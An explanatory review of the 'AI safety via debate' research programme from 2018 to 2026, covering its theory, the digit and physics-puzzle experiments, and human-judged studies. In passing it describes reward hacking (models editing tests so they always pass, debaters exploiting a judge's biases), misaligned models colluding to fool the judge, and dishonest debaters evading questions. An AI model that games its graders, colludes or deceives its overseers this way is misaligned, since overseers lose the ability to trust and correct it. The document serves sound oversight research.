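# AI safety via debate, 2018–2026: training programmes and human-judged experiments

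## What debate means in AI safety, and two ways to use it

In AI safety, debate is a game in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who could not reliably settle the question alone decides which system wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. A debate can also help someone make a decision without training the systems, and for several years most experiments took this simpler form. Success in one use is only partial evidence that debate will succeed in the other.

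### The supervision problem

Developers shape language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the well-scored ones more likely. The method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, warn that where people cannot do this, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are. If a correct report and a convincing wrong one get the same score, training does not favour the correct one.

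*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives several reasons why human reviewers are likely to miss mistakes in research done by AI systems. Optimisation mainly leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and these may not resemble the mistakes a human colleague would make. Some of the arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow. AI systems that share weights and training data also tend to make similar mistakes, so a second AI's opinion is weaker evidence than it seems.

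Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising a system accurately when the supervisor cannot check its work directly. Most proposals use AI to help the supervisor. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web post that announced the paper of the same name, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors lack the expertise but may still be able to tell which witness has the better argument.

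### One debate

Suppose a town council wants to know whether it can cancel a bus contract this year without paying a penalty. Two copies of a language model have read all 300 pages of the contract, but the town clerk, who will judge their debate, has only twenty minutes.

One copy answers that the town can cancel, because clause 14 allows it with ninety days' notice. The other copy objects that clause 14 covers only routes opened before 2020, and that a schedule at the back dates this route to 2022. The first replies that 2022 is the year the operator renamed the route, which has run since 2016. The second points to page 212, which records that the 2016 route closed and that a new one took over its number. The clerk finds the entry on page 212 and rules for the second copy.

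The two copies are the debaters, and the clerk's ruling is the verdict. The debater who gave the disputed answer is the proposer, and the one who attacked it is the critic (some papers call them Alice and Bob). The clerk never assessed the whole contract, because the debaters narrowed a question about 300 pages to one about a single entry, which she could check. But she might well have ruled against a correct answer if the critic had made a plausible complaint that the proposer failed to answer.

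In many experiments, the researchers assign each debater one of two fixed answers instead of letting debaters choose their own. One debater therefore always has to argue for a false answer.

### The verdict as an answer

Suppose the clerk now tells the council not to cancel. The debate has helped the judge decide a question, but it hasn't changed any model. This is called inference-time use, because "inference" is the field's word for running a finished model. The same model may well cite clause 14 again if it is asked the same question tomorrow. If the council wants protection against that kind of error, it has to hold a debate for every question, and each debate takes twenty minutes of the clerk's time.

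### The verdict as a reward

In training use, the same debate is also used to adjust the model. When the clerk rules, a program records a reward of 1 for the critic and 0 for the proposer. A training algorithm then uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numerical values that determine what it writes.

The adjustment works by reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a reward, and the algorithm makes the choices in the better-rewarded attempts more likely and the choices in the others less likely. No one has to show the model a correct answer. One debate about a bus contract changes almost nothing, but the hope is that over many thousands of questions, a proposer that cites clauses without checking which routes they cover will keep losing to critics that do check, and training will make checking more common. This depends on the judge rewarding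 the right debater often enough.

A single model can play both debaters through self-play, in which it trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give one model different instructions for the proposer and critic roles and update it on its attempts at both. Another model judges each debate by voting eight times, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a 2023 progress update on debate, Anthropic described a rule that rewarded the winner by the margin by which the judge model preferred its answer and penalised the loser by the same amount. Under either rule, one debater's gain is the other's loss, which gives each a reason to expose the other's errors.

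Brown-Cohen and Kenton use debate only during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the 2026 paper, they explain that at deployment they keep only the proposer's first answer. The council would put its question to the trained model and get one reply, with no debate and no clerk. They accept that the critic may lie, which may seem odd in a method meant to produce honesty. They compare the critic to a highly motivated attorney, whose job is to attack the answer as hard as possible whether or not it is right. They care whether the first answer is correct and aligned.

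The two uses can also be combined. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a debate is informative only if both debaters are trying to win, and that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. To catch bad behaviour in a deployed system, they would therefore train the models through debate first and then sometimes run a full debate as a check.

### Judge accuracy and answer accuracy

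Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right, and answer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is right, whatever the judge decides. The invented numbers below cover the same 100 questions before and after training. The reward is 1 for each answer the judge accepts and 0 for each answer the judge rejects.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the proposer | 50 | 80 |
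| Right answers that the judge accepts | 40 of 50 | 50 of 80 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 40 of 50 | 15 of 20 |
| **Answer accuracy** | **50%** | **80%** |
| **Judge accuracy** | **80%** | **65%** |
| Average reward for a right answer | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The proposer has improved a great deal, but the critic has become better at attacking sound answers, so the judge now rejects 30 of the 80 right ones. Debate is now less useful to a council that relies on verdicts, because inference-time use depends on judge accuracy. The training still succeeded for a developer who will discard the critic and ship the proposer, because training use is measured by answer accuracy. The reverse is also possible, since a proposer that made more frequent but cruder mistakes would make the judge look very accurate.

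Training can work with a mediocre judge because it needs only a reward that favours right answers on average. In the right-hand column, a right answer still receives a reward of 0.63, compared with 0.25 for a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* makes this point by analogy with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed and imperfect source of reward can still improve a model. However, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that when the judge's feedback is not fully reliable, the accuracy of what the model learns can suffer disproportionately.

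Falling judge accuracy can also be a symptom of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the grading without doing the task better. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that are asked to solve a programming problem and instead edit the tests so that they always pass. In debate, AI systems can exploit the judge, who may be swayed by length or a confident tone. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the judge's performance and the proposer's answer accuracy separately throughout training. In their comparison runs without a critic, both fell while the reward kept rising.

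Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for anyone interested in alignment. If a model picks its own answer, a judge who always believes it can be accurate without supervising anything. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would also be right over 90% of the time, even though it would reward a lie as much as the truth. They propose measuring the difference between a model's reward for arguing the true answer and its reward for arguing the false one. If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. For a judge who always believes the model, it is zero.

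Their argument has an exception that affects how to read the older experiments. When two identical debaters argue for opposite answers at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is under study, so the new measure becomes equivalent to a measure of the judge's score. Judge accuracy in that format is therefore relevant to training, because it indicates how strongly the game, as the debaters play it now, rewards the truth. It cannot show how the debaters will play after thousands of updates. These experiments also cannot report answer accuracy, because the researchers assigned the answers. Julian Michael described the resulting gap in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*: experiments had shown that the supervisor can become more accurate, whereas the aim is to train models that are more accurate themselves.

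### Who debates, who judges, and what changes

Three questions are enough to place almost any debate experiment: who debates, who judges, and whether the researchers train anything.

The debaters may be people, existing models given written instructions to debate (prompted models), or models whose weights have been changed by practice at debating (trained models). Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest arguers available, so they recruited competitive debaters from New York University for their main experiments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used prompted models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

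The judge may be a person or a model, and both can judge the same debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and also used a range of weaker language models as judges. Models are faster and cheaper judges than people. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), too many for people to assess quickly enough to steer a training run.

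Researchers can train the debaters, the judge, both or neither. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study led by Samuel Arnesen, trained both. A frozen judge is one that stays fixed while the debaters are trained. Best-of-N sampling is a low-compute substitute for training. Researchers sample N arguments from a model and keep the one the judge rates highest. This imitates some of the pressure to persuade but doesn't change the model's weights, so it counts here as no training.

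| Study | Who debates | Who judges | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People; in some sessions a prompted model | People | Nothing |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Trained models | A model | The debaters, and in some runs the judge |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Prompted models | People and models | Nothing in the main experiments |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024 | Prompted models | Models | Nothing |
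| *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, 2024 | Trained models | A model | The debaters and the judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Trained models | A frozen model | The debaters |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Prompted models | People and models | Nothing |

"Human-judged" and "inference-time" are separate properties, although they often occur together. A debate is human-judged if a person decides the winner, and inference-time if the verdict isn't used to train the debaters. The fourth row of the table has neither a human judge nor training. None of these seven studies uses human verdicts to train the debaters, but that design is coherent and close to the original one. Irving and colleagues suggested saving human time by training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates.

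Researchers who test debate without training models may still be interested in it as a training method. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) thought it sensible to check how debate behaves at inference time before training on it. They used judge accuracy as a proxy, and say they offer no direct evidence about debate as a training method.

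Most of these experiments test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, tries to persuade the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF and had the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that it also resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues remark, beating it amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

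Many experiments also need the judge to be weaker than the debaters. Researchers usually arrange this by letting the debaters read a text, typically a long story, that the judge cannot see. This is convenient because they do not have to find debaters who are cleverer than the judge. But lacking a document is different from being unable to follow the reasoning even with the document, and the systems that worry researchers will probably put people in the second position at least as often as the first.

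## OpenAI, 2018: debate proposed as a training method

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in May 2018, while working at OpenAI. They began with tasks that are progressively harder for a person to supervise. A robot arm can learn to pick up a block by imitating a person. Nobody can demonstrate how an oddly built robot should do a backflip, but people can judge its attempts, which is enough for RLHF. In harder cases, a person sees the answer and still can't tell whether it is right, because the flaw is too subtle. Irving and colleagues imagined training a system to point out such flaws. But a claimed flaw may itself be mistaken in a way the person can't detect, so something has to point out flaws in that claim, and so on, with debate as the natural limit of the sequence.

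They wanted human judgement to shape the systems during training because they thought a system's incentives would be hard to repair afterwards. They write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, and a model answers those and then learns from the combined answer.

Irving gave a fuller history a year later in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had worried that splitting questions up would be too inefficient to compete with less safe methods. Then the Go program AlphaGo showed how much a system could gain from searching through possible moves in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. He realised that a model trained to find flaws and a model trained to find flaws in those flaws would be playing such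 a game. He also thought debate required less of the person. Someone splitting up the question of whether to hire an applicant may never consider whether the applicant's name is influencing them, but a critic can bring it up.

### The rules

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
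4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, a developer can stop at step 2 and take the answer. In the 2019 interview, Irving described more thorough options for important questions. The system could play a thousand debates against a model of the judge to get better evidence about the answer, or the user could judge a few debates to learn the reasons behind the answer.

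The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. The proposer says Alaska. The critic says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick it. The proposer replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the critic answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence doesn't determine when to stop, because the judge might have felt sure at every stage so far.

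A proposer who switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through would lose, even if Hawaii were the best choice, because Bali was enough to rebut Alaska. This rule suits training, where the aim is to get the proposer to open with the best answer next time, though it would be odd in a conversation between people who are learning from each other. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's claims to win, whereas competitive debaters are penalised for leaving any argument unanswered. The two rules keep a debate short because the players follow a single line of argument and never have to list everything relevant to the question.

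The same approach can handle answers too long for the judge to read. If each debater writes a hundred-page report, the judge can decide the debate on one bad paragraph that the opponent has found. For a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, the debaters would hold one debate for each action.

### The hope that lying is harder

The proposal depends on what the paper labels its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, Irving and colleagues hoped that three things would follow: first, that at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could; second, that ordinary training methods could get close to an equilibrium and stay there; and third, that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

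"AI safety via debate" gives the success of self-play in board games as the main reason for optimism about training. A novice shown a single Go move by AlphaZero can't tell whether it is good. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for the reply to that, until the game is over and anyone can count the score. In this sense AlphaZero already learned by debate, with the rules of Go as the judge. The comparison is weakest where debate most needs it to hold, because a human judge can make mistakes or be persuaded to pick the wrong winner, while the rules of Go always determine the winner correctly.

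Irving and colleagues reasoned that if an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, so a system trained to play optimally would end up honest. The proposed game doesn't require either debater to lie, but in the paper's experiments one debater had to be honest and the other had to lie.

### What a judge can settle by hearing a debate

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, to estimate how far debate could extend the range of problems a judge can decide. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Theorists use this as a rough definition of "feasible". The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

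NP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A program can check a list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a list than trying every group of 300. Whether a fast way exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open when Fortnow wrote in December 2026.

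PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a program can try every candidate solution in turn and reuse the same memory each time. It also includes problems whose answers have no known short proof, such as which player wins a turn-limited game of Go if both play perfectly. Theorists widely suspect that PSPACE is larger than NP, but they have not proved it.

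Each class corresponds to a way of supervising a system:

| What the judge does | What the judge can settle | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question alone | P | Supervised learning from examples |
| Checks one system's answer | NP | Reinforcement learning with one agent |
| Hears an answer and one reply | Σ₂P, a class that contains NP | Two-round games |
| Hears a debate whose length can grow with the question | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

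A small example shows why the reply matters. Suppose the question is whether there is a day when all three members of a committee can meet, and the judge has time to check only one diary entry. The proposer names a day, the critic names a member, and the judge checks that member's diary for that day. If the member is free, the proposer wins.

| | Priya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | free | busy | free |
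| Tuesday | free | free | free |
| Wednesday | busy | free | free |

This table is a game tree with nine possible endings. If the proposer names Monday, the critic names Tom and wins. If the proposer names Tuesday, the critic has no winning reply, so the right answer is yes and a proposer who plays well will win. If Lena were busy on Tuesday, every day would have a conflict, the critic could win whichever day the proposer named, and the right answer would be no. The judge reads only one entry in either case, but if both debaters play perfectly, the judge can tell from that entry the answer to a question about all nine.

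Without a critic, the proposer would choose both the day and the member. It could name Monday and Priya, who is free that day, and win even in a week when no meeting was possible. A careless critic would be almost as bad. If the proposer named Monday and the critic named Priya instead of Tom, the judge would accept a day that Tom can't make.

The judge learns whether *there is* a day such that *for every* member the entry is "free". Each extra pair of turns adds another "there is" and another "for every". With two choices per turn, a debate of twenty turns has more than a million possible endings, and the judge sees only one of them. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a polynomial number of turns and a polynomial-time final check.

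Irving and colleagues use prime counting to illustrate what longer debates can do. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven primes among the whole numbers from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). It has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures have to add up to seven, so at least one is false. If it correctly claims four from 0 to 7 and wrongly claims three from 8 to 15, the critic picks the second half. The proposer then has to split its three between 8–11 and 12–15, and again at least one figure must be false. After four rounds, the proposer is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime. The judge checks that number and rules for the critic.

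The judge has done a few additions and one primality test. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the range contains more than 10³⁰ candidates, but the debate needs only about 100 rounds. A proposer that gives the true total at the start can give true figures at every later split, so the critic can't win. The same halving works for a long computer simulation. The proposer states the result at the end and at the midpoint, the critic disputes one half, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step.

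These results depend on the very generous assumptions that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge, though limited, never makes an error. In the prime game, the proposer has to know the exact count and the critic has to know which half is wrong. The best counting method the paper cites would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion, for 100-bit numbers. Debate saves the judge that work, but the debaters still have to do it. If neither debater can find the error, a false count may stand. Irving and colleagues called the results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. Later theoretical work, beginning with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), tries to limit how much computation the honest debater needs.

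The halving method also fails for processes that involve chance. If every step of a simulation includes random noise, a dishonest proposer can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and the critic has no single bad step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so the paper's one machine experiment uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters see the whole digit, while the judge sees only the few pixels they reveal.

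Irving and colleagues trained two small image classifiers as judges to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels. The judge trained on six pixels was correct 59.4% of the time, and the one trained on four was correct 48.2% of the time. The researchers then kept both judges fixed. In each debate, the honest debater argues for the true digit and the liar argues for a false one. They take turns revealing single pixels, up to a total of six or four depending on the judge. They can choose misleading pixels but can't fake them. The winner is the debater whose digit the judge rates as more likely.

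In the main version, the liar has to name its false digit before either debater reveals a pixel. It gets nine attempts at each image, one for each wrong digit, and wins if any of them succeeds. This makes the result comparable with the judge's unaided score, because a judge working alone must also rate the right digit above all nine others to name it.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar not committed | Honest debater wins, liar committed |
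|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Making the liar commit to one wrong digit mattered a great deal. Without that rule, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can switch to whichever one best suits the pixels already shown. In the hardest case, with four pixels, no commitment and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the judge did with random pixels.

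Even with commitment, the judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because their rules allowed debaters to reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence that a digit isn't an 8 is a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater could not show it.

Irving and colleagues trained only the judge in this experiment. The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game before each move and favours the moves that tend to end in a win. The search ran 10,000 continuations per move and used the judge to evaluate the end of each one. AlphaGo combined this kind of search with a neural network trained to identify promising moves, but the digit game was simple enough to play without such a network.

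The 2018 paper proposed debate as a training method but did not demonstrate it. The experiment supports the first hope above, that strong play favours honesty, in one very simple game. It offers no evidence on whether training would find strong play or keep it stable. The search had full access to the judge on the test images, and the paper describes the set-up as a model of ideal debaters that generalise perfectly. Trained debaters, however, would have to cope with questions they had never seen.

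The debaters in the digit experiment were not trained, but readers can easily think they were, because the paper's abstract proposes training by self-play just before it reports the digit results, and Irving spoke loosely of training the debaters in the Future of Life Institute interview. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that a study by Kovařík later that year showed how to train an image classifier using debate.

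### Cats and dogs

OpenAI also released a website where three people could play a similar game with photographs. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which it is. The debaters can say anything they like and draw rectangles to show the judge where to look. Each may also reveal one pixel per debate, and these pixels are the only information the judge can be sure is genuine.

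The option to reveal one pixel also lends weight to claims about pixels that stay hidden. If the honest debater falsely claims that a certain spot is green, the liar can reveal that pixel to disprove it, so a liar who lets the claim pass has in effect conceded it. In the paper's example, the honest debater says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that it is an eye, and says that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater points out that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to keep inventing details that fit everything said so far, until the two disagree about the colour of one spot and the honest debater reveals it.

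Staff at OpenAI played the game informally and found that the honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues wrote in the web post announcing the work that they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is mentally hard. The result is encouraging, but they published no count of games and left formal experiments for later. A practised AI system might also invent consistent details much more easily than a person can. They acknowledge that someone could accept that debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

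### Can people judge well enough?

Almost half of the paper's discussion of risks concerns the judge. Irving and colleagues begin with belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If the proposer opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the critic may be unable to change the judge's mind, especially if the rebuttal relies on something that both debaters know but the judge doesn't believe. Irving and colleagues use the complexity argument to suggest that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but nobody knew whether people were above that level. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better judges, changing the instructions or teaching people to judge. If those fail, it may be enough to know which kinds of question people can't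 judge.

A fair judge might also be unable to follow the debate. Suppose two systems are debating a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the other says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a single inference full of unfamiliar terms. In principle, the judge can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at such checks. Even a person who could follow each step of a hundred-statement debate might lose track of the debate as a whole.

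A debate follows one line of argument, but some conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence rather than one decisive point. A debater can summarise the evidence and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works if the pieces simply add up, but it isn't clear that it works when they interact in more complicated ways.

When a question is too hard, the best result is for a debater to admit it. The judge should therefore reward a debater that successfully argues that nobody can settle the question within the limits of the debate. But if judges reward this too readily, debaters will claim ignorance about everything. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance an acceptable failure but wrote that successful lies "could be disastrous".

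Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a related objection in MIT Technology Review's news article on the proposal, *How can we be sure AI will behave?* He argued that the systems may already need a good grasp of human values to debate questions of value in terms a person can follow, though the training was meant to provide that grasp. Irving had a similar concern about the model that would stand in for human judges during training. He told the Future of Life Institute that if this model has to reach human level before it can judge well, developers would have to solve alignment for the judge before they could use debate to solve it for the debaters. He hoped that judging would turn out to be much easier than debating, but regarded the question as unresolved.

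During training, two debaters might both become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to whichever one starts lying again first. Real systems will only approximate perfect play, and Irving and colleagues had no solid argument that nearly perfect play is nearly honest. A debater that expects to lose may gamble on a misleading claim, much as a losing Go player starts a risky fight. Graded scores in place of a win or loss might discourage this. Debate could also take more resources than training a system to answer directly, in which case developers might not use it.

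"AI safety via debate" also acknowledges that training systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. The paper considers rewarding both debaters for honesty, but no one has a definition of honesty that could be built into the reward, and two systems with a shared reward could agree on the same lie. The paper therefore keeps the game zero-sum.

### What to test with people first

Many of these questions are about human judges, so researchers could study them without waiting for better language models. Irving and colleagues proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. The debaters could be experts in a subject the judge doesn't know, or have much more time or information than the judge. Researchers should assign sides at random, because people may be inclined to tell the truth, and a test of debate needs someone who is trying to lie. One version would replace the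 photograph with a Wikipedia page that only the debaters can see, and let them reveal a single word of it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei particularly wanted tests on moral questions, including fairness, where judges are likely to be biased. An experimenter could choose a subject on which people's unaided answers show a known bias and measure whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three. It would also help to ask judges for their opinion after each statement, because the debate hasn't settled anything if the last statement still sways them as much as the first.

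In the 2019 interview, Irving described two ways to move from images to language. One was to run all-human debates. The other was to train models on very short debates, in which a critic might only point to the doubtful phrase in an answer. OpenAI ran all-human debates in the second half of 2019, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes that work.

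## OpenAI, 2019–2020: people play the debaters

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked social scientists to help run the all-human debates suggested in 2018. The open question was about human judgement, and no model could yet argue well enough to help answer it. With people in every role, the experiments would involve no machine learning, so a psychologist could run them without knowing any. The approach was similar to Wizard of Oz, an existing technique in research on how people use computers, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that hasn't been built yet, except that Irving and Askell didn't plan to hide anyone.

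Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's existing tendencies. It should improve judges who drop a bias once someone points it out, but judges who like hearing their biases confirmed would reward debaters that pander to them. Irving and Askell took some hope from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that certain amateurs predict world events better than many professionals and that a little training helps almost everyone. Perhaps researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

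### What would make a fair test

The experimenters have to know the right answer, or they can't tell whether the judge found it. The judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to sound plausible. The judge needs something to check, since a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless. The full argument has to be too long for one debater to write out. Debaters who lie should not give themselves away in ways that an AI system wouldn't, for example by hesitating.

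The cat-and-dog game did not meet this last condition, because a judge could expose a human liar just by giving both players fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible.

Debates between experts, another idea from 2018, would be more realistic. OpenAI staff informally tried a few on questions in theoretical computer science and let the debaters quote small amounts of Wikipedia. In one debate, even the layperson in the room picked the liar, because the honest debater never noticed that the layperson had misunderstood the question. In the next, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could interrupt with questions. That judge and several others who read the transcript afterwards identified the honest debater. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, Irving called the silent judge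 of the 2018 paper a mistake, because people need to ask questions and say what they currently think.

Irving and Askell also made the bias test suggested in 2018 more concrete. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded white or African American, and found that the name affected the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell proposed adding a few steps of debate to the decision. The experimenters wouldn't need to know who deserved the job, only that the answer shouldn't depend on the name.

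Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would make debate look safer than it is. The important question is how well people judge when the debaters play as well as possible, and human volunteers may be reluctant or unpractised liars. An honest debater could then beat them in the experiment but lose to a trained model. Irving and Askell therefore thought a failure might be easier to believe than a success. They used OpenAI's announcement of the essay to advertise full-time posts for social scientists.

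### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired for this work, ran the experiments in the second half of 2019 with Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. Their first design resembled an ordinary psychology study. Debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines: the workers' accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. The second baseline is similar to consultancy, which came later.

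Barnes and colleagues gave up this design. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The team concluded that honest debaters needed a systematic advantage and that beating a baseline wouldn't establish one. They instead set a target that judges find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Checking this was also much faster than collecting enough data for a statistical comparison.

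From then on, they ran debates, and whenever a dishonest debater won, they worked out how, changed the rules to block that strategy and tried again. If a set of rules held up, they planned to test it with harder questions and offer a bounty to anyone who could break it. Nobody trained a model, but this was research on debate as a training method. They expected that rules that survived could be used to train systems that know more than their judges, and that a dishonest strategy no rule could stop would be a warning that such training might reward false answers.

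Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) The team wanted puzzles that judges often got wrong and debaters understood thoroughly. They dropped one about a slinky, the toy spring, because videos showed what it did but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation.

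The debaters were team members and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. One was honest throughout and the other defended a worse answer. The judge knew that exactly one of them was honest, and so could look for signs of a lie without weighing two whole cases. Barnes and colleagues argued that this was a fair simplification, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under these conditions, honesty is the best strategy. They were less sure that it would suit training, because a model that starts out dishonest may never learn to be honest if the judge rewards only complete honesty.

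Later, the team recruited judges through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would be about something the judge found hard.

### Changing the rules

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters did well by being evasive. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density, the dishonest debater claimed not to understand and replied with a new question. The judge struggled to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. The table lists this problem and others that the team tried to fix.

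| What a dishonest debater could do | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Each debater makes a few short claims and objects to the other's. The next round is about one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate. |
| Make true claims that together suggest a false answer | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
| Change the meaning of a word between rounds | Debaters can cross-examine earlier copies of each other. |
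| Return to the same pointless dispute again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose what the next round is about. |
| Exaggerate how likely a claim is | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities. |

The payment rule relies on the debaters knowing something the judge doesn't. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can only guess which accusation to look into, but the physicists know which mistake is real. An honest debater can afford to pay for several rounds to pursue a real mistake, because exposing it wins back more than the search cost, while a liar who pays to pursue an imaginary mistake never gets the money back.

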